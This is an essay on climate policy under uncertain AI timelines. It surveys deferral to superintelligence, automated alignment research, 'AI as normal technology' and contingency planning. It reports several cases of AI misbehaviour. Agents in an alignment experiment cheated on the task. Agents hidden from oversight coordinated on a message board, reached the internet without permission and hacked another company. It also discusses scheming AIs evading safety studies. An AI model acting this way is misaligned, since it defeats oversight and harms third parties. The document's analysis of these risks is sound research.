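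Carlsmith adds that people could continue checking the work after AI starts doing it. Conitzer doubts that they could keep up if progress became very fast or the judgements very complex. Checking also takes labour. *Automation collapse* argues that people who validate the AI's methods by testing them will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, much as they would for methods written by people.

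Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the plan could fail even if none of the AIs is scheming. Somebody has to judge whether the experiments show that the next AI is safe, and people are unreliable judges of this. Training an AI to win their approval removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but here they could be exposed by a misaligned AI that is already in use.

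They also worry that studies resting on the same assumption can all be wrong together. As an invented example, suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing that an AI is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. But if they all rest on one assumption about how AI behaves, which has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten would miss the scheming if it is, the chance is about 1 in 10. The danger is greater for automated research, because copies of one AI share the same training and are likely to share the same blind spots.

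### Results from automated alignment research

Experiments in 2026 showed that AI can already do some alignment research well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude working on a small version of the problem of supervising a superintelligence, in which a weak AI model had to teach a stronger one. Scores ran from 0, if the stronger model ended up no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

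The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks it had not been developed for, but only 0.47 on coding. It made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some of the agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and told the stronger model to give the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right.

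In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems. Their agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, in small AI models. For all ten, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Human researchers, 28 in total, submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best of these ideas on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

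In another experiment, closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create alignment training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is evidence that one AI can help to align a better one, but it covers only one small step in capability and the ten kinds of misbehaviour that the audit measured.

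All these experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check with a score, by experiment or by formal proof, and less hopeful about questions that people can settle only by thinking about them. He would use AI on the checkable work first, including work on better ways to check the rest. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because companies can ultimately measure an AI's capabilities by things like revenue but have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess its alignment. AI could then speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind.

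People can therefore defer a good deal of alignment research, but not all of it. They still have to make sure that the first AI researchers are trustworthy, decide what to measure, and leave enough time for the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's first condition applies to these tasks, because people must do them before the AI that could help exists.

### If nobody can align a superintelligence

This case assumes that an aligned superintelligence is possible. According to *IABIED Book Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Their claim does not rule out building an aligned one with better techniques. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely.

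Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects more generally that there is no fixed target to align AI with. People disagree about what they want from AI, and they change their minds, partly because of AI itself. He argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. He cites proofs that a finite number of tests cannot in general certify an AI's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

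These proofs concern the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and they don't show that every system is unsafe. Supporters of deferral could reasonably accept a low risk instead of a guarantee of safety, but the risk would have to be very low, because even rare failures add up when a system is used everywhere.

His last point is a problem for the deferral argument even if alignment succeeds, because systems that are each aligned can still produce a bad result together. If every power company owned an AI that faithfully did what the company wanted, total emissions could still rise, just as they can when the companies employ loyal people. An aligned superintelligence might work out how to prevent this, but governments would still have to agree to follow its suggestions.

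Carlsmith also considers that even unlimited research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough to align a superintelligence. Society would then have to do without one or enhance human researchers, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. If it did without, the government would still have to cut its emissions and would have no superintelligence to help, which is one of the cases the deferral argument leaves out. People who think alignment is impossible and want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence therefore have good reason to want the emissions cuts to continue.

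## The case for making policy as if no intelligence explosion will come

People who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely or irrelevant also want the emissions cuts to continue, for different reasons. Some think AGI is nowhere near. Some think governments already know how to cut emissions and lack only the will. Others think a sound policy should work however fast AI advances, so that nobody has to settle that question first. Faster AI progress would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

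### No roadmap to AGI

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that AGI is not near. It argues that nobody needs to fear a rogue superintelligence soon, because AI companies don't know how to build AGI, but that the race to build it could help push the climate past a point of no return.

They are responding to Chan and colleagues, who they say never specify which advances would turn automated research into an intelligence explosion. Better AI depends on model designs, chips, data and training environments, and progress on any of these could stall. It might also require a new discovery in cognitive science. No one has a roadmap, they argue, since anyone who had one would already have built AGI. They call the remaining hope, that AI systems will find the way by themselves, "pure speculation". They conclude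 that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be "vanishingly slim".

Most of this is reasonable, and Chan and colleagues discuss several of the same bottlenecks. But the last step is weak, because a missing roadmap is as good a reason to distrust anyone who is 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive by 2030 as anyone who is 95% sure that it will. Hattiangadi and colleagues themselves call the claim of imminent AGI "highly uncertain" a few lines before they treat it as negligible.

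They also ask why machines should be able to work out something that the people who built them cannot. But in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The best defence of their position is that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws this distinction in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He expects self-improving AI to become faster and more efficient, which is easy to measure, but not necessarily more creative, because nobody knows how to test for that.

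The automation of AI research so far makes it hard to maintain that there is no evidence for a coming intelligence explosion. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff were copying short snippets of code out of chatbots between 2023 and 2025. *Is This the Singularity?* reports that Anthropic's models were writing 80% of its new code by May 2026, and AI agents have since taken the lead in a growing share of its research. But writing code is not enough for an explosion, as Hattiangadi and colleagues say. If AI does 80% of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project finishes in a fifth of the time. Even a much better AI can't improve on that until it takes over some of the remaining 20%, and the trend doesn't show that AI is about to do so.

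Someone can also believe that AGI requires a discovery not yet made and still expect it soon. Hassabis thinks AI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs" yet expects AGI around 2030, according to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. He has an interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, but the two beliefs are consistent.

The weaker conclusion is enough for the government with the climate budget, since even a 20% chance of AGI would be a poor reason to cancel power lines. But a 20% chance would be a good reason to prepare for AGI, so Hattiangadi and colleagues need the tiny probability to justify their joke about readers buying "Terminator insurance".

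Their bad news about AI's energy use also needs qualification. They cite forecasts that AI will account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. That would do real harm, but the other 97% of consumption would still be the larger part of the problem. Their point about timing is stronger. They say emissions must fall by 18% before the end of the decade for the world to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. If AI progress kept accelerating, they would have to give up their claim that AGI is a remote prospect, but they could still say that an AGI built in 2032 would come too late to help with those cuts.

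### A shortage of will

Other critics assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will arrive. Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, imagines that people finish building it in 2035, at a cost of $15 trillion, and ask it how they can live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to decarbonise the world economy immediately. When they ask how, it replies that they have had the roadmap since the early 2020s and that it is only repeating their own research. The work needs more than $6 trillion of investment a year, and it has become harder while they waited, because they burned more fossil fuel to power data centres, hid the debts they ran up to build them, and let the planet keep warming.

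Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, says that climate change is a "willpower problem" that technology companies mistake for an information problem. He wants the United States to tax carbon and rebuild its grid instead of waiting.

The dialogue is effective, but Friedman wrote both parts, and he assumed that a superintelligence would have nothing to add to the research of the 2020s. A real one might find a way to do the same job for $2 trillion a year. Governments lack the will to pay partly because the bill is so large, so a cheaper method would require less political will.

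Friedman's best evidence is the difference between countries. China is building twice as much solar and wind capacity as all other countries combined, and has built the largest network of ultra-high-voltage lines to carry the power to its coastal cities. Uruguay's grid runs almost entirely on renewables. Apart from tariffs, these countries choose from much the same panels and turbines as the United States does, so technology can't explain most of the gap. But because the comparison is between countries with roughly the same technology and different politics, it can't show whether cheaper technology changes politics. Testing that would require following the same country through a large fall in prices, which Friedman doesn't do. China may be building so much partly because solar power became cheap.

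Cheaper technology probably changes some political decisions. Suppose a heat pump costs a household $4,000 more than a gas boiler and the government wants a million households to switch. The government would have to spend $4 billion on subsidies or make people pay the difference, and either could lose it an election. If an AI-designed pump cost only $500 more, the subsidy would fall to $500 million. If the pump were cheaper than the boiler, many households would switch without any vote in parliament.

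Closing an old coal plant is harder. The owner has already paid for it, so new clean power has to cost less than running the plant, and even then its workers may fight the closure. A power line needs the consent of landowners, however cheap the cable is. Waiting for AI might therefore make the heat pumps much easier to pay for but leave the government with the same arguments about coal plants and power lines, and fewer years to settle them.

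Friedman also argues that once warming passes certain tipping points, even fusion power could not solve the problem. He is right about fusion, but the full damage can come long after warming passes a tipping point. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a LessWrong post, notes that warming may commit the West Antarctic ice sheet to melting fairly soon, though the melting would take a very long time. People would have time to move away from the coast, and perhaps to look for a way to slow the loss, but that is a poor reason to let the melting start.

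### Who gets to make the bet

Noah Gordon's Jacobin article makes the argument more political. He thinks AI probably won't fix climate change under capitalism, and could do so only if the public took control of it. He sees in Huang's promises an older case for delay, which he associates with the economist William Nordhaus. In his models, Nordhaus gave future damage much less weight than present costs, reasoning that later generations would be rich enough to afford it.

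The results of such models depend heavily on the discount rate. At 4% a year, $1 trillion of damage a century from now counts as about $20 billion today, and at 1% it counts as about $370 billion. Nordhaus expected the future people who bear the costs to be richer, while Huang expects them to have better machines. Nordhaus gave a rate that economists could dispute, but Huang gave no number.

Public control would let a government direct computing power towards batteries instead of advertising. But it would also give that decision to the institutions that, in Friedman's view, lack the will to tax carbon. Gordon's remedy therefore works best in a country that has already overcome much of this lack of political will.

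Marcus's narrower complaint is that Schmidt had no right to make his bet for everyone else. Schmidt seemed to assume that AI would be worth almost any environmental harm. Marcus says that nearly all of AI's benefits were promises at the time, while predicting environmental harm required assuming only that companies would keep building bigger models. He wants independent scientists to estimate the odds and downsides of any such bet before society votes on it.

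Some of the results promised from AI have since arrived, at least in mathematics, so the first half of this is dated. The demand for a vote still holds, because it would apply even to a bet with good odds. But voters might choose Schmidt's side, since his bet requires no sacrifice from them now, and that would appeal to a public short of willpower.

Faster AI progress alone would not refute Friedman, who has already granted the superintelligence. He would have to concede a good deal if AI made clean energy so cheap that most of the hard votes became unnecessary, or if it could change the politics directly. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion, suggests in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI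 will have such powers, and predict in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, AI could create the missing political will, but the vote that Marcus wants would then mean very little.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Companies first have to turn a better model into products, people have to start using them, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around these products. In the *What will be left for us to work on?* keynote, Narayanan calls this last stage the slowest and says it has barely begun.

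His example is the electric factory. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came when they laid out the whole factory around the assembly line, a change that took about 40 years and also meant training and hiring workers differently.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease. Hospitals that have been through this will be slow to trust the next tool. Narayanan's team has since found that AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over roughly two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

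On this view, AI companies could speed up their own research as much as they liked and the effects on everyone else would still come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that don't require governments to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion. They think such estimates have no real basis, because an insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player knows the deck, but nobody has anything similar for AI. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their general strategy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and keep working. The measures they list, which they call "no regret" policies, include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

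The "no regret" test comes from writing about the risks of AI, but the government could also apply it to its climate budget. A power line passes easily because it can carry electricity from today's wind farms or from a fusion plant in 2045, and data centres need it as well. A 30-year contract to buy today's batteries does badly, since a better battery would leave the government paying for the old kind. "No regret" is a slight exaggeration even for the power line, because the line costs money that the government might later wish it had saved. The test is therefore more useful for deciding what to buy than for deciding how much to spend.

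On some questions, no policy works well both with and without an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and the open release of powerful models, so that defenders everywhere can use them. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. On this question, a government therefore has to judge which future is more likely.

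Policymakers who assume no intelligence explosion will come would also need to know when to change course, and a company's announcement would be a poor trigger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that a declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event". No test result marks the moment when AI starts to transform an economy, whereas the explosion of the first atomic bomb was unmistakable. In their view, officials would learn more from watching how businesses and laboratories use AI.

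### Whether resilience can keep up

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, but the boldest users set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. AI companies are bolder still, because they face little regulation and can use a new model in their own research immediately.

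This reply is strong for chatbots and AI research. It is weaker for energy, because installing a transmission line takes far longer than a doctor needs to start using a chatbot.

The forecasters also object to waiting for proof. In early March 2020, some observers saw how fast COVID was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others replied that this relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well elsewhere. By the time proof came, it was late to prepare. A government that takes three years to draft AI rules could also be late if an intelligence explosion took six months.

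Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that resilience allows institutions to react nimbly to effects that nobody foresaw. But somebody has to build those institutions beforehand. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track", which is more reassuring if the transformation takes decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, the West can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

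None of this is a reason against cutting emissions at the ordinary pace, which is already slow. The AI Futures Project even uses climate change as an example of preparing too late. Its forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, yet they wish earlier generations had begun a concerted expansion of nuclear power, because that expansion could now take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what would prove them wrong. In September 2025, they said that their thesis held even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. Two months later, they and some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything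 people can but faster and cheaper, came into use within a decade. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. He still doubted that self-improvement in a laboratory would bring superintelligence, since medical trials, for example, can take 10 to 15 years.

If progress kept accelerating, those who forecast slow change would have to give up that forecast before most of their advice. The Asterisk essay lists measures that both camps support, including independent audits of AI companies and more expertise in government. Their advice on open models is different, because a government that changed its mind would have to do so early. Nobody can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

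## The case for preparing for an intelligence explosion without relying on it

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want governments to prepare for AGI as armed forces prepare for wars that their own analysts think unlikely. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, is titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and compares AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners may disagree about the odds of such events, but they work out a response anyway. They ask whether an event is plausible, whether it would matter a great deal and whether coping with it would take preparation.

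A government that gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance by 2035 and one that gives it 50% could both answer yes to all three questions, though the second would probably spend more on its plan. Much of what they would do also appears on Narayanan and Kapoor's list of resilience measures, but resilience is meant to help with any shock, while a contingency plan is for a particular one.

The military comparison is limited because planners can learn from many past invasions, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the preparation they recommend could come too late if the shortest credible forecasts are right. They see this as a reason to start immediately.

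### Policies that assume a timeline

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into two groups. The first are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a technology quite unlike today's. They include building officials' understanding of AI, developing the ability to test AI systems, tracking progress, and creating forums where countries can coordinate. The second make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if powerful AI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't. A government may still choose policies from the second group, but it should say which timeline each one depends on and plan to reconsider the policy as evidence comes in.

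Reliance belongs in the second group. A minister who cut the mitigation budget under this rule would have to write down the year by which AI must arrive for the cut to be justified, and the evidence that would lead the government to restore the money. Schmidt, Altman and Huang specified neither the year nor the evidence.

The RAND report also recommends basing different policies on different evidence. Security policy should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if no one can buy it. Officials therefore need to test models before release and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for innovation should continue regardless of forecasts, because research programmes and computing infrastructure take years to build and are expensive to stop and restart.

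Labour policy can wait for visible effects such as lost jobs and falling wages, but the programmes for responding to them have to be prepared in advance. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits need years of legislative and administrative work. They also admit that a gradual response depends on disruption being gradual. If AI automated a large share of office work at once, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

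Mitigation isn't on their list. Most mitigation resembles innovation policy, because building power lines also takes years and suffers when work stops and starts. The tasks a government has deferred, such as the search for battery materials, are more like security policy. Officials should return to them when an AI has shown that it can do the work, for instance by proposing a material that holds up in a laboratory.

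### What preparation costs

A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulators could panic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will only have paid early for testers and monitoring that it can use anyway.

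Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing case. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and block defensive uses of AI. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so governments tend to underrate them. The argument for preparing also has no natural stopping point, because someone can always defend a little more spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

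Each side is right about a different kind of preparation. For example, a hypothetical team of 50 people who test AI systems, at $200,000 each, would cost $10 million a year, which is cheap even if the government never needs them. But a licensing law that keeps small companies out of the market does harm every year, whether or not an intelligence explosion comes. The cost argument is strong for building up knowledge and much weaker for restrictions. It would fail if the money for preparation came from the mitigation budget, because a false alarm would then also lead to extra emissions.

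### Visibility, constraint and adaptation

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, offer a more detailed programme. They want governments to see how far AI companies have automated their research, to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and to prepare society to adapt to one.

The first step is to make companies' internal AI research more visible, because companies use their newest systems before anyone else does and could automate much of this research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies send governments and outside auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide their research spending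 between people, experiments and running AI. Companies would also report incidents involving their internal systems. Governments could go further and place independent inspectors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

The second priority is controlling the pace of development. A government might set conditions for continued development, limit how far capabilities can rise in a given period, or arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research workloads. It might also require companies to test some systems on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to do alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into another AI company, Hugging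 Face. Chan and colleagues also recommend that countries share warnings, develop ways to verify agreements and run war games.

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted law granting such powers could let a government slow down every company except its favourite, and that delaying AI also delays its benefits.

Adaptation includes emergency plans for mass job losses, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI. It also includes safe ways for officials to use AI in their work, limits on how governments may use it against citizens, and better medical defences against biological attacks.

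The main reason to prepare in advance is speed. On the paper's central estimates, AI progress would be ten times faster than today about 18 months after AI research was fully automated, if no other bottleneck appeared. If a parliament began an 18-month legislative process when full automation arrived, companies would be making a year's worth of today's progress every five weeks by the time it finished.

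Some defences also depend on things that AI can't speed up much. AI might help people design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself. People have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient, and the factories would have to exist already.

Governments can pass a law now that lets a regulator pause research workloads and wait to activate it, because the evidence is still mixed and restrictions are expensive. The law does little harm until the regulator uses it, but the risk of abuse begins when it passes, and companies may move their data centres to avoid it. The climate plan can use the same arrangement at less risk, by passing a faster permit process for pilot plants now and leaving it dormant until there is an AI-designed plant to build.

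### Korinek's scenarios

The economist Anton Korinek, one of Chan's co-authors, had proposed something similar for economic policy in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023). He reasons like an investor who spreads money across many assets. Because leading experts disagree so sharply about AI, he thinks it would be unwise to plan the economy around a single scenario.

Korinek considers three scenarios. In the first, AI raises productivity much as the internet did. In the second, AGI arrives gradually over about 20 years, and in the third, it arrives within three to five years. He gives each a probability above 10% in *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), his slides for the Joint Vienna Institute. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, he also urged US senators to use scenario planning.

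Korinek proposes that governments test their economic and financial policies against every scenario and reform those that fail. Taxation is one candidate for reform, because a state that raises most of its money from wages would be short of revenue just as people lost their jobs. He also suggests introducing small basic incomes that a government could increase when necessary. The hard administrative work, such as finding everyone and setting up the payments, would then be finished before the emergency.

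This kind of preparation can be expensive. Paying 50 million adults $10 a month would cost $6 billion a year. The payments would not be wasted if AGI never came, because people would still receive the money, but a government might prefer to build the payment system and leave the amount at zero.

Korinek wants teams of experts to keep updating the probability of each scenario, whereas Sarma and colleagues want planners to debate precise probabilities less. These positions are compatible because a government can decide to write a plan without an agreed probability, but needs at least a rough one to decide how much to spend on the plan.

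### Making near arrival the central assumption

The AI Futures Project thinks a contingency plan is too weak a response, because its forecasters consider an early intelligence explosion the most likely outcome. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave a median estimate of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

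The group first made its case in *AI 2027*, a story published in 2025 in which superintelligence leads either to human extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President Vance read it. Because it is a story, the forecasters had to commit to specific events, and a reader who rejects the ending has to find the step at which events would go differently. Its message for policy is that the default path is a disaster and that governments will have little time to change it.

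The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan for governments, which the group calls Plan A and stresses is not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal in which neither country has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

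Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the plan rests on four principles:

- Buy time by replacing an intelligence explosion with steady progress.
- Make AI research transparent, so that companies publish how they train their models. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that this should cover everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the most powerful AI.
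- Keep the deal reversible by destroying newly built data centres if it collapses, so that a renewed race would not go even faster than the old one.

Inspection may be easier than it sounds. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and the first round of monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The authors still put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20%. Even if governments did adopt it, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

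The people who expect superintelligence soonest want to delay it by ten years, which should worry anyone who relies on it to solve climate change. A government that had stopped cutting emissions would have to wait out that delay. In Plan A, companies already have AI better than top human experts by the mid-2030s, and that AI could do energy research, which makes the delay less harmful. But the scenario also has economies growing so fast that governments limit them to one doubling a year. Such economies would need enormous amounts of energy, and a country without power lines would struggle to produce it cleanly.

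### Objections to Plan A

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts the plan's apparent assumption that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted the safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence with China, because most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The commenter adds that an alarmed government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

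In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that detailed policies for superintelligence are premature because nobody yet knows enough about such systems to regulate them well, and because politicians will consider serious proposals only once human-level AI is in wide use. Until then, Leicht would protect governments' ability to make good decisions by reducing the harm to jobs, giving more countries access to advanced AI so that fewer feel threatened, and bringing people who understand AI into government.

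Leicht's advice depends on AGI arriving some years before superintelligence, and Leicht says it doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. If the gap lasts five years, governments will be able to write better laws by waiting for AGI, but if it lasts six months, the laws will become politically possible at about the time they become useless. A government that doesn't know which to expect could follow Leicht's advice on most subjects but draft the emergency powers now.

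Progress could also turn out slower than the forecasters expect, and a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would change in that case. Some of its measures would hardly matter, since a ban on explosive progress doesn't constrain a company whose progress is slow. But Kokotajlo's list of early steps includes limits on computing power, such as requiring companies to use 80% of it for customers and only 20% for research. That rule would restrict research from the first day, whether or not an explosion was coming.

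### Whether action counts for more if time is short

Someone can accept that early arrival is unlikely and still want to plan mainly for it because they think effort achieves more in that case. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives three reasons. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so each person's work makes more difference. Plans can fit today's companies and institutions, which will still be recognisable in two years but perhaps not in fifteen. The danger is also greater if AI arrives soon, so there is more of it to remove. The commenter adds that work designed for short timelines usually remains useful on longer ones.

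Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years and an 80% chance that it comes later, and that an hour of work does three times as much good in the early case. The early case then has a weight of 0.6 (0.2 × 3) and the late case a weight of 0.8, so the early case deserves about 43% of the attention. That is more than twice its probability but less than half of the total. The early case would deserve more than half only if work did more than four times as much good there.

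It is unclear whether the advantage is that large. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that early AI brings a higher risk of takeover and that fewer people are preparing for it, but points out that extra years give people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. It also estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because a small group would be less likely to seize power.

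On those figures, a person trying to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more in that case. The authors think that experienced people who can start work immediately probably meet this condition, while funders should aim for a date closer to 2035. They recommend that people working on other aspects of the future plan for timelines of ten years or more. They admit that they might have ranked the timelines differently on another day, so their numbers support little more than the conclusion that which timeline to prioritize depends on the kind of work.

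By the same reasoning, mitigation should be planned around long timelines, because emissions cuts do the most good if AI arrives late or never. A government that accepts this argument should aim much of its AI preparation at short timelines and its climate budget at long ones. These plans are compatible, just as a household can reasonably buy both fire insurance and a pension.

### Credibility and named dates

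In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends hedging against early AI without relying on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability, while continuing with work that is useful only if there is more time. He thinks governments hedge far too little. A minister who hears that AI might come soon or late is tempted to pick the convenient answer, and Ord compares this minister to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also argues against waiting for certainty, because by then only the crudest measures will be left.

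But Ord suspects that some people who work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging, and betting on an early date can lose them credibility. A forecaster who names a year may mean there is an even chance of a later arrival, but most people think they can start to complain once that year has passed. Ord expects this reaction to *AI 2027*, which was meant as an illustration but which many news outlets reported as a firm prediction. According to the discussion below his essay, the median of one author, Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, and another author's was 2031. They kept 2027 because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work.

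If 2027, which is about to begin, ends without an intelligence explosion, opponents may use the date to discredit preparations that are still needed, including ones whose value never depended on it. Ord's suggested wording for the public would be harder to discredit: leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

Officials can also avoid the problem by tying a plan to events instead of dates. A plan that takes effect when AI does half of AI research isn't discredited if that hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

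### A trigger at half of AI research

The RAND report suggests that if AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away. The government in the running example could use this threshold to trigger its contingency plan, but it would first have to define what counts as half of AI research.

Whether AI has passed the threshold at Anthropic depends on what officials count. If they count new code, it did so months ago. But if they count research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, the company's figure in August was 26%, about halfway to the threshold.

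Neither measure shows how much faster research has become. A writer at Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. It is also unclear how much a productivity gain speeds up AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a gain of roughly fortyfold and argues that about fivefold would be enough. A fourfold gain would be nearly enough by Redwood's estimate but far too small by Anthropic's.

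*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several measures of automation together. Companies could record their spending on staff and on computing power, how their researchers use their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often it tries to subvert its instructions. If researchers used most of their time to check AI's work and the company also spent far more on computing power than on staff, the government would have better evidence of automation than it would get from only the share of code that AI writes.

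The evidence would also have to come from inside the AI companies because, as Anthropic says, public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Those companies have reasons to misreport the speedup. A company that expects inspections to start at 50% may prefer to report 49%, and one that is raising money may prefer to exaggerate its progress.

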